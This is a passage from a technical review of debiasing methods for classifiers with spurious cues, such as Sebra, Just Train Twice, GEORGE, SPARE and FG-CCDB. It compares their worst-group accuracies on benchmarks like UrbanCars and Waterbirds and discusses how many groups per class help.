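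The two methods also differ in their negatives. Sebra's contrastive loss never compares images from different classes, so only the ordinary loss keeps the classes apart. The contrastive loss also pushes apart images of the same class that the ordinary loss pushes toward the same side of the boundary. Images with the last rank have no positives, because nothing in their class ranks lower, but they can still serve as positives for other images.

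Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing pairs. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Same class, different prediction | Any class, same prediction | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, any prediction | 82.2% | 79.2% |
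| Same class | Different class | 62.3% | 61.5% |

The second row is closest to Sebra, because most images with the same prediction also belong to the same class. It did worse than the original rule on both datasets, although the CelebA result varied by 5.9 points between runs. Sebra might therefore do better with negatives from other classes, but Kappiyath and colleagues did not test this.

The last row is contrastive learning by class alone, which uses no information about the cue. On Waterbirds it did no better than ERM, which reached 62.6%. On CelebA, where ERM reached 47.7%, it provided about a third of the full method's gain.

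### How much the second step contributes

Zhang and colleagues also compared Correct-N-Contrast with Just Train Twice by giving both methods the same output from the first step. They used coloured digits in five classes, with the colour matching the class in 99.5% of the training images. They took the true colours as the first model's predictions, then replaced a share of them at random.

| Predictions replaced | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast |
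|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Replacing 1% of the predictions with random ones adds about 0.8% of the training set to the error set as false alarms, if the replacements are equally likely to be any of the five colours. That is more than the 0.5% of images that are bias-conflicting. Correct-N-Contrast lost less accuracy, and its lead grew from about 2 points to almost 10. The 2-point lead without noise is within the variation between runs, but the overall pattern suggests that changing only the second step can gain several points. When Sebra beats Just Train Twice, part of its lead may come from contrastive learning rather than the ranking.

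On datasets with one spurious cue, identifying the cue more accurately helps only slightly. The first model's predictions matched the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images. Using the true background and gender labels instead raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. The true labels also split the images in two, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from measuring how much of the background is visible.

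Several cues leave more room for improvement, as a theorem by Zhang and colleagues helps to show. For each class,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ constant × D + sampling error,

where D is the largest average distance between the representations of any two groups in the class. Each UrbanCars class has four groups, so six pairs of groups need to be close together. A correct ranking into four tiers pulls all six pairs together. A split by background pulls together only the four pairs whose backgrounds differ. However, the other two pairs also move closer indirectly. If cars with only the usual background and cars with both usual cues both end up near cars with only the usual object, they must also be near each other. The theorem therefore gives a reason to align all the groups, but it doesn't show that this requires a ranking.

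### Sebra's debiasing results

Kappiyath and colleagues ran Sebra four times on each dataset and compared its average results with those of older methods. One of these, DebiAN, trains one network to discover biases and another to avoid them. The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Kappiyath and colleagues reported, except for BAR, where it shows test accuracy. For UrbanCars and the smiling task on CelebA, the accuracy drops they reported also imply an average accuracy for the two groups that lack both usual cues ("no cues").

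| Method | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, no cues | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, no cues | BAR | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.2% | 28.4% | 36.0% | 52.7% | 68.0% | 66.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 35.6% | 34.0% | 35.5% | 52.9% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 33.3% | 55.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| DebiAN | 30.1% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 53.9% | 69.9% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | – | 44.5% | – | 32.2% | 69.2% | – |
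| Sebra | 73.8% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Group DRO, with cue labels | 75.7% | 75.2% | 37.9% | 81.0% | – | – |

Sebra did best in every column among the methods without cue labels. On UrbanCars it nearly matched group DRO, which had labels for both cues. Sebra's average accuracy there was 92.5%, about 5 points below ERM's.

How Sebra compares with other methods depends on the accuracy measure. On UrbanCars, Sebra is 40.5 points ahead of Just Train Twice in worst-group accuracy but 19.5 points ahead on images without the usual cues. On CelebA, group DRO is far behind Sebra on one measure and far ahead on the other.

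These columns can't all come from the same runs. On UrbanCars, the inconsistency described earlier for ERM also appears for Learning from Failure, DebiAN and group DRO, whose worst groups score above the average of the two groups without the usual cues. For all of these except group DRO, the standard deviations for worst-group and average accuracy are identical, which suggests a copying error. On CelebA, the drops reported for group DRO imply that no group scored below about 62%, so the 37.9% must have another source.

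Kappiyath and colleagues took the older methods' UrbanCars drops from Li and colleagues. Several of their worst-group accuracies, including both results for Just Train Twice, are identical to those that Hu and colleagues reported with Echoes. Those accuracies came from runs tuned without cue labels, whereas Sebra was tuned with them on these two datasets, so some of Sebra's lead may come from tuning.

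Echoes itself is missing from the comparison. Its worst-group accuracy was 58.7% on the CelebA task and 48.5% on UrbanCars, which would have made it Sebra's closest rival among methods that don't use cue labels. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) also tested older methods on a smiling task with gender and age as cues. Just Train Twice reached 62.7% in those runs, only 2.6 points below Sebra's result. The ERM result in *BiasFlow* was 40.3%, close to the 36.0% in the table, although the two experiments may have used different images.

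### MultiNLI, BAR and ImageNet

On MultiNLI, Sebra leads Just Train Twice by 72.3% to 69.1% in the table by Kappiyath and colleagues, but that lead disappears with the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported in the original Just Train Twice paper. AFR, which uses graded weights, reached 73.4%. A ranking has less opportunity to help on this dataset because negation is the only known cue.

The BAR result is more convincing because nobody used cue labels to tune Sebra on this dataset. Sebra beats DebiAN by 5.5 points, or about 36 of the 654 test images. Both methods' results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs.

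On ImageNet, Kappiyath and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell with watermarks, changed backgrounds and artistic renditions. They also measured how much a watermark raised accuracy on cartons. Their table of results includes Last Layer Ensemble, which is given the types of cue in advance.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, watermark | Drop, background | Drop, renditions | Gain on cartons |
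|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.1% | 26.6 | 5.5 | 56.0 | 40 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 15.7 | 6.8 | 55.7 | 32 |
| Sebra | 74.9% | 14.8 | 3.2 | 54.8 | 25 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 3.8 | 54.9 | 10 |

Sebra's accuracy dropped less than Just Train Twice's for all three cues. But its ordinary accuracy was lower, so the two methods were almost equal with the watermark, at 60.1% and 59.9%. Sebra's advantage was clearer for backgrounds, where Just Train Twice did worse than ERM. The results suggest that Sebra is better than Just Train Twice at reducing reliance on one cue without increasing reliance on another, but they don't show whether its finer ranks are responsible.

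### The missing ablation

Sebra differs from Just Train Twice in both steps, so comparing the two can't show what the ranking adds. Isolating the ranking's effect would require a test like the one proposed earlier, which keeps the contrastive step fixed and makes only the ranking coarser. Kappiyath and colleagues did not run such a test. When they removed parts of the ranking algorithm, they measured the effect only on Kendall's tau, not on the debiased classifier's accuracy.

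On UrbanCars, four inputs to the same contrastive step would answer most of the question:

- random ranks, to measure what the contrastive step gains without information about the cues
- the error set of Just Train Twice, treated as two ranks
- Sebra's own ranking, cut into two ranks
- the four true combinations of cues, to show how well a perfect ranking would do

Running each version four times would take about 14 hours on one graphics card. Until someone does this, the other experiments give only a rough estimate. On the coloured digits, contrastive learning gained 2 to 10 points over larger weights when both used the same predictions. If it gained as much on UrbanCars, it would explain up to about half of Sebra's 19.5-point lead over Just Train Twice on images without the usual cues. The rest could come from better identification of the two cues, from finer ranks or from tuning.

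### UrbanCars results in 2026

Sebra's UrbanCars results come from a ResNet-50 trained on the biased images. Many newer studies start from large pretrained encoders, networks that turn images into representations, and leave them unchanged. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* trained only a linear classifier on the encoder's output, without any debiasing, and reported the lower of the accuracies on the two groups that lack both usual cues. This was 38.71% with CLIP and 62.90% with SigLIP, which both learned from images and captions, and 80.65% with DINOv3, which learned from images alone.

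An ordinary classifier on DINOv3 thus scored higher than Sebra or group DRO did with a ResNet-50. The measures are similar, since the worst of the eight groups is usually one of the two without the usual cues. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 62 images per group, in which case 80.65% would mean 50 correct images and have a standard error of about 5 points. Each encoder result also comes from a single run. The comparison is weak evidence about rankings, because nobody has combined Sebra with DINOv3, but it shows that the choice of encoder can matter as much as the debiasing method.

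The same study also debiased the encoders' output without ranking or splitting the images. The researchers selected pairs of images from different classes that the encoder represented as very similar. With CLIP on UrbanCars, this selected 986 of 16 million possible pairs. Of these, 94.8% shared at least one cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. The researchers then trained a single linear map to push these pairs apart and pull dissimilar images of the same class together. With CLIP, accuracy rose to 81.2%, averaged over three runs. With DINOv3, it rose only to 83.87%, a gain of two correctly classified images. Contrastive learning can therefore counteract two cues at once without explicitly ranking the images.

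Pretraining does not guarantee good results, however. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on UrbanCars without training them on it. The models compared each image with written descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car". Three models with similar ImageNet accuracies, between 83% and 85%, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Worst-group accuracy had a correlation of only 0.05 with model size. These results are not comparable with Sebra's, because a model that never sees the training set can't learn its correlations. The results reflect only the biases from pretraining and the wording of the descriptions.

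Like Kappiyath and colleagues, Deng and colleagues used a ResNet-50, but they added a penalty to the training loss. For each class and cue, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the average representation of images with the cue and that of images without it. In effect, this method splits the images in two for each cue, using true labels. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7% for ERM and from 74.1% to 87.5% for group DRO.

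Both results with the penalty are higher than Sebra's 73.8%, but the penalty requires labels for both cues, and ERM's baseline accuracy also differs between the studies. ERM reached 56.7% in the study by Deng and colleagues, compared with 33.2% in the Sebra comparison and about 20% in the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Alavi, possibly because Deng and colleagues grouped the images by one cue at a time. Assuming equally large groups, ERM's accuracy in the study by Li and colleagues was about 55% on all images with an unusual background and 57% on all images with an unusual object.

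| Source | Model and method | Cue labels in training | Accuracy measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappiyath and colleagues | ResNet-50, Sebra | No | Worst group | 73.8% |
| *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing* | DINOv3, no debiasing | No | Worse group without usual cues | 80.65% |
| *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing* | DINOv3, linear map | No | Worse group without usual cues | 83.87% |
| Sarridis and colleagues | SigLIP, no training on UrbanCars | No | Worst of eight groups | 86.4% |
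| Deng and colleagues | ResNet-50, ERM | No | Worst group | 56.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | ResNet-50, group DRO with penalty | Yes | Worst group | 87.5% |

Even group DRO is an inconsistent baseline. It reached about 75% in two of these comparisons, but *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source framework for running many debiasing methods in the same setup, reports poor results for it on UrbanCars and attributes them to group DRO being suited to datasets with a single cue.

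High worst-group accuracy may also depend mostly on the final layer. Deng and colleagues debiased networks for hair colour on CelebA, then retrained only the last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7% for group DRO and from 81.1% to 36.5% for Just Train Twice, close to the 40.0% of an ERM network under the same test. Accuracy might fall less for contrastive methods, which are designed to change the representation, but the test included neither Sebra nor Correct-N-Contrast.

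## When more than two groups help

Researchers can also divide each class into several groups without ranking them. These groups can separate an urban car that lacks only the usual background from one that lacks only the usual object. Counting missing cues cannot separate them, because both lack one cue. But more groups mean smaller groups, and it is hard to choose a suitable number of groups when the cues are unknown.

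### Clustering a trained network's representations

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Compress the network's representation of each training image to a few dimensions.
3. Divide the images of each class into clusters with similar representations.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

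The clusters should reflect the network's weaknesses. If two kinds of image had the same distribution of representations, the final layer would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means the network represents them differently, and the larger the gap, the easier they are to separate.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the *silhouette score*. For an image whose average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

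s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 for points in tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for points on the border between two. The score alone often misses small clusters, which tend to have low accuracy. GEORGE therefore also tries a finer clustering and filters out the extra clusters that look spurious.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for hair colour on CelebA, where group DRO with true labels reached 89.3%. The CelebA clusters were poor. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a large pretrained network instead, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained representations worked worse than GEORGE's own.

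A useful third group doesn't always lead to a better classifier. In a set of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign images contain a coloured patch. In 70% of its runs, GEORGE also separated the images without a patch by whether doctors had needed a biopsy, without being given biopsy labels. This revealed that the classifier did worst on the biopsy cases. But retraining only raised the score on those cases from 0.875 to 0.876, where 1 means that every malignant lesion scores higher than every benign one.

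### Clustering outputs in the first epochs

SPARE, by Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, clusters a network's outputs after only one or two epochs. Yang and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a simple network behaves almost like a linear model early in training. They show that a cue's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to

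(strength of the cue)² × (images in the class with the cue − images in the other class with it) / (all images).

In UrbanCars, the second factor is (3,800 − 200) / 8,000 = 0.45 for both city backgrounds and urban objects. If the two cues were equally strong, cars with only the usual background and cars with only the usual object would therefore have similar outputs, and clustering could merge them.

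SPARE also uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters in each class. It then draws each image with a probability proportional to (1 / cluster size)^λ. With λ = 1, all clusters in a class have equal weight. Yang and colleagues use λ = 2 or 3 when the silhouette score is below 0.9, which gives smaller clusters more total weight than larger ones. If the waterbird clusters matched the true groups of 1,057 and 56 images, λ = 2 would give the smaller one 95% of the weight and λ = 3 would give it 99.7%. Their choice of λ = 3 for Waterbirds makes more sense if the small cluster also contains many ordinary images.

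The table shows the worst-group accuracies from their comparison. The coloured digits are the same five-class set that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| GEORGE | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
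| Group DRO, with group labels | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

The UrbanCars column is meant to show average accuracy minus the largest drop. It lists 76.9% for SPARE, but the reported drops imply 87.7%. With either figure, SPARE leads Just Train Twice by at least 21 points and exceeds Sebra's 75.2% on images without the usual cues.

These results do not show that SPARE's advantage comes from having more groups. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as dogs and insects, SPARE used two clusters in every class, so its improvement there came from a better split. Yang and colleagues found that the network associated green leaves with insects, and labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand to test this. Accuracy on the worse of the two minority groups was 92.3% with SPARE, 80.8% with ERM and 75.0% with Just Train Twice.

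The second step also mattered. On Waterbirds, SPARE's groups gave 86.2% with the upweighting from Just Train Twice, 87.6% with group DRO and 91.6% with SPARE's own sampling, so changing only the weights gained up to 5.4 points.

### One objective at two levels of detail

The closest thing to a direct test of finer groups comes from Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*. Their earlier method, *class-conditional distribution balancing* (CCDB), weights the training images to minimize

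I(z, y) − H(y).

Here y is the class and z is a biased model's representation of the image, which mostly reflects the cue. I(z, y) is the mutual information between them, or how much you can learn about the class from the representation. It is zero when z has the same distribution in every class. H(y) is the entropy of the class shares, which is highest when all classes have equal weight.

CCDB describes each distribution by a single Gaussian, or bell curve. If a class has several backgrounds, its representations may form several clumps, which one Gaussian describes badly. The finer version, FG-CCDB, has the same objective but divides each class into groups according to the biased model's predictions. To make that model as biased as possible, Zhao and Zhang first train it on a random 10% of the data. They then repeatedly select the half of each class that the model classifies most confidently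 and train a new model on those images.

This method can form ten groups per class when there are ten classes, but only two when there are two, so on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments the "fine-grained" version is a two-way split within each class. The first three rows show worst-group accuracy. The others show accuracy on unbiased test images for coloured digits and for a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption. The percentages in those rows are the shares of bias-conflicting training images.

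| Dataset | Most groups per class | CCDB | FG-CCDB | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 90.48% | 90.56% | 0.08 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 2 | 85.27% | 89.22% | 3.95 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 75.00% | 78.52% | 3.52 |
| Coloured digits, 0.5% | 10 | 83.20% | 89.02% | 5.82 |
| Coloured digits, 5% | 10 | 96.37% | 98.21% | 1.84 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 10 | 55.07% | 55.28% | 0.21 |
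| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 10 | 67.78% | 71.69% | 3.91 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 10 | 74.64% | 78.06% | 3.42 |

The finer version gained almost nothing on Waterbirds. With only two clumps at fixed positions, a class's average already determines how many of its images are in each clump, so one Gaussian may be enough.

The small gain on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% probably has a different cause. Only about 25 images per class are bias-conflicting, which leaves roughly three for each of the nine other corruptions, compared with about eleven at 2%. But the coloured digits have similarly small groups at 0.5% and still gained 5.8 points, so the minimum useful group size depends on how hard the class is to learn.

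FG-CCDB differs from CCDB in more than the number of groups. It identifies the cue differently and also changes the weights. Let M(i, j) be the number of images in class j that the biased model assigns to class i, P(i | j) their share of class j, and q(i) the share of all images that the model assigns to class i. To give every class the same mix of cues, each image would need a weight proportional to

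q(i) / P(i | j).

Zhao and Zhang then divide this weight by M(i, j), which overcorrects. If the biased model identified every background in Waterbirds correctly, landbirds on water would get 87% of the landbird weight and waterbirds on land would get 98% of the waterbird weight, reversing the correlation between background and class. Dividing by class size instead would give both classes the intended mix of 74% land and 26% water.

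The published formula makes the largest weight about 1,180 times the smallest on Waterbirds. Zhao and Zhang report a ratio of 1,000, so they probably used the formula as written. They defend such strong weights by arguing that the large groups are more varied.

Their ablation shows how much the weights can matter. With true cue labels, group DRO reached 57.3% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the 5% setting, while the FG-CCDB weights reached 78.5%. Using inferred labels instead lowered the FG-CCDB result by only half a point.

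Results on UrbanCars are further evidence that two groups per class can be enough. FG-CCDB's average accuracy was 93.0%. The reported drops imply accuracies of 88.8% on images with an unusual background, 85.6% on those with an unusual object and 88.1% on those with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% on images with both. The split thus handled two cues without separating images by which cue they lacked.

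### Distances and verified text cues

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also use two groups per class, but find them by distance. They calculate the average representation of each class and flag every sample that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. They analyze a simplified model in which the core feature has strength 1, the cue has strength B and the cue agrees with the class with probability ρ. Their condition for separating the bias-conflicting samples perfectly is equivalent to

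(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1.

At ρ = 0.95, the cue has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature.

The method then averages the centres of the flagged and unflagged samples with equal weight. The cue has opposite values in the two sets, so it cancels out and the core feature remains. The method then uses a simple transformation to move all samples towards this balanced centre and trains a new final classifier on the result. *Let Samples Speak* reports that this improves worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 20% on four image and text tasks and one medical dataset, with only a few minutes of computation.

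If the model is extended to two cues, such a split would fail when one cue is much stronger than the other. If the background and the object in UrbanCars were equally strong, the method would flag only the ten urban cars that have neither usual cue, and averaging would nearly cancel both cues. If the background were much stronger, the method would flag all 200 urban cars on country backgrounds. The object would still match the class for 95% of the cars in each set, so averaging would not cancel it.

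*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) builds separate groups for several cues in text. A language model proposes patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and writes a short program to detect each one. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it correlates with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label, UNMASK treats the pattern as a cue the classifier uses.

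With two classes, each cue defines four groups, since it can be present or absent in either class. UNMASK draws the same number of samples from each of these groups, pools the samples for all cues and retrains the last layer. Nine cues therefore need 36 groups instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination of cues and classes.

A sample balanced for one cue can remain unbalanced for another. In UrbanCars, a set balanced by background has objects that match the class 95% of the time, and a set balanced by object has backgrounds that match the class 95% of the time. Pooling the two sets in equal parts would weaken both cues but not remove them, because each would still match the class in 72.5% of the images.

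On CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task, nine verified cues raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a standard text model, from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ten single words chosen by their correlation with the label gave 64.8%, and 68.2% if they first had to pass UNMASK's statistical tests. Adding a tenth cue that had failed the test of its individual effect lowered the result by 1.17 points, less than the 1.94-point variation between runs.

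Better cues did not help every debiasing method. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a *product of experts*, which trains a small model on the cues alone so the main model can learn what is left. UNMASK's cues gave 66.0% with this method, and the single words gave 69.3%. UNMASK also can't find cues that are hard to express as a simple program, such as writing style.

### How exact the groups need to be

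Kumar's blur test raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, although it flagged almost twice as many images as there are bias-conflicting ones. Kumar argues that giving extra weight to an ordinary image does much less harm than overlooking a bias-conflicting one.

The flagging rates help explain the result. Kumar gives the flagged and unflagged images of each class equal weight. This reduces waterbirds on water from 95% to about 74% of their class's weight, and landbirds on land from 95% to about 82%. The background still predicts the class, but much less reliably, which can be enough if the network also recognizes the birds.

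The classes also differed as these numbers suggest. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23.5 points, to within 5 points of the result with true labels. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3.2 points, to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. The result shows that a rough split can work, but not how often, because it comes from a single run on one dataset. Kumar also did not vary the amount of blur or compare the method with published ones under the same conditions.

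There can be too many false alarms, as in GEORGE's clusters on CelebA. The cluster for blond men contained about six times as many images as there are blond men in the training set, whereas the factor was two in Kumar's test.

In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern, that groups inferred from a model's behaviour may not match a real cue such as colour or gender. They therefore use an image-generating model to break each picture into visual concepts, and select the concepts that most strongly activate a biased classifier. They then apply a threshold to these concepts to label the cue as present or absent, which again splits each class in two.

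SPARE's exponent λ controls how strongly training favours small groups, which is a separate choice from how the groups are formed. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 for the coloured digits, 2 for UrbanCars and 3 for Waterbirds. A comparison that changes both the groups and their weights can't show which change caused an improvement.

### The cost of small groups

Smaller groups make accuracy harder to measure. If a classifier has accuracy p on a group, its measured accuracy on n images has a standard error of

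√(p × (1 − p) / n).

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 images and 3.5 for 200. A random fifth of the UrbanCars training set, held out for validation, would contain only about four images with neither usual cue, giving a standard error of 25 points for that group.

Looking for the worst of many groups makes this problem worse. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of eight groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 62% with 10 images per group and about 76% with 200. Sohoni and colleagues also found that too many clusters make worst-group estimates unstable and too pessimistic.

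This affects training because methods without group labels often use such estimates to choose the final model. On Waterbirds, GEORGE reached 76.2% when Sohoni and colleagues chose the model by its accuracy on the worst cluster, but 83.8% when they used the true groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) repeatedly splits groups into easier and harder parts and also estimates worst-group accuracy without labels. The rank correlation between its estimate and the true value during training was 0.92 on CelebA but only 0.43 on a digit dataset in which one digit is rare.

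Small groups also make training noisier, because a few images get most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average. Giving the four combinations of cues equal weight reduces the effective size of an UrbanCars class from 4,000 to about 144. The two-way split that multiplies the weight of every image with an unusual cue by 361 leaves about 410, and it also stops both cues from predicting the class.

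Weighting the four combinations equally also makes wrong labels more damaging. Each of the ten rarest images then carries 2.5% of the weight in its class, compared with 0.25% under the two-way split. *Discovering Latent Groups* therefore sets a maximum weight for each dataset when it reweights its groups.

### Which differences need their own group

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets, grouping the same samples in different ways. Some groupings did much better than ERM, the baseline without debiasing, while others did worse.

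One task is to detect a lung condition in X-rays, with a pacemaker as the spurious cue. The cue matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so a classifier that relies on pacemakers will perform differently for men and women. Balancing the sexes would change nothing, because they are already equally common in each class.

Giving equal weight to the four combinations of diagnosis and pacemaker makes the pacemaker uninformative overall. Splitting the images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups produces the same weights, because the two classes mirror each other. But the pacemaker would still agree with the diagnosis for 73% of one sex and 36% of the other, and a network that can detect the patient's sex could use this difference. Balancing all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex removes it. Dividing the original four groups at random into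 eight does not, because it leaves the weights unchanged on average.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely each grouping allows the weighted training data to match the unbiased test data. By this account, an extra group helps if it allows a correction that the existing groups do not.

Four conditions therefore favour more than two groups:

- **Several cues:** a second cue, or an interaction between cues, still predicts the class after the best available two-way split.
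- **Enough images:** the rarest group is large enough to train on and to measure.
- **Few wrong labels:** mislabelled images do not make up much of the rarest group.
- **A suitable second step:** the training gives the groups different weights or comparisons, and these improve on what a split can achieve.
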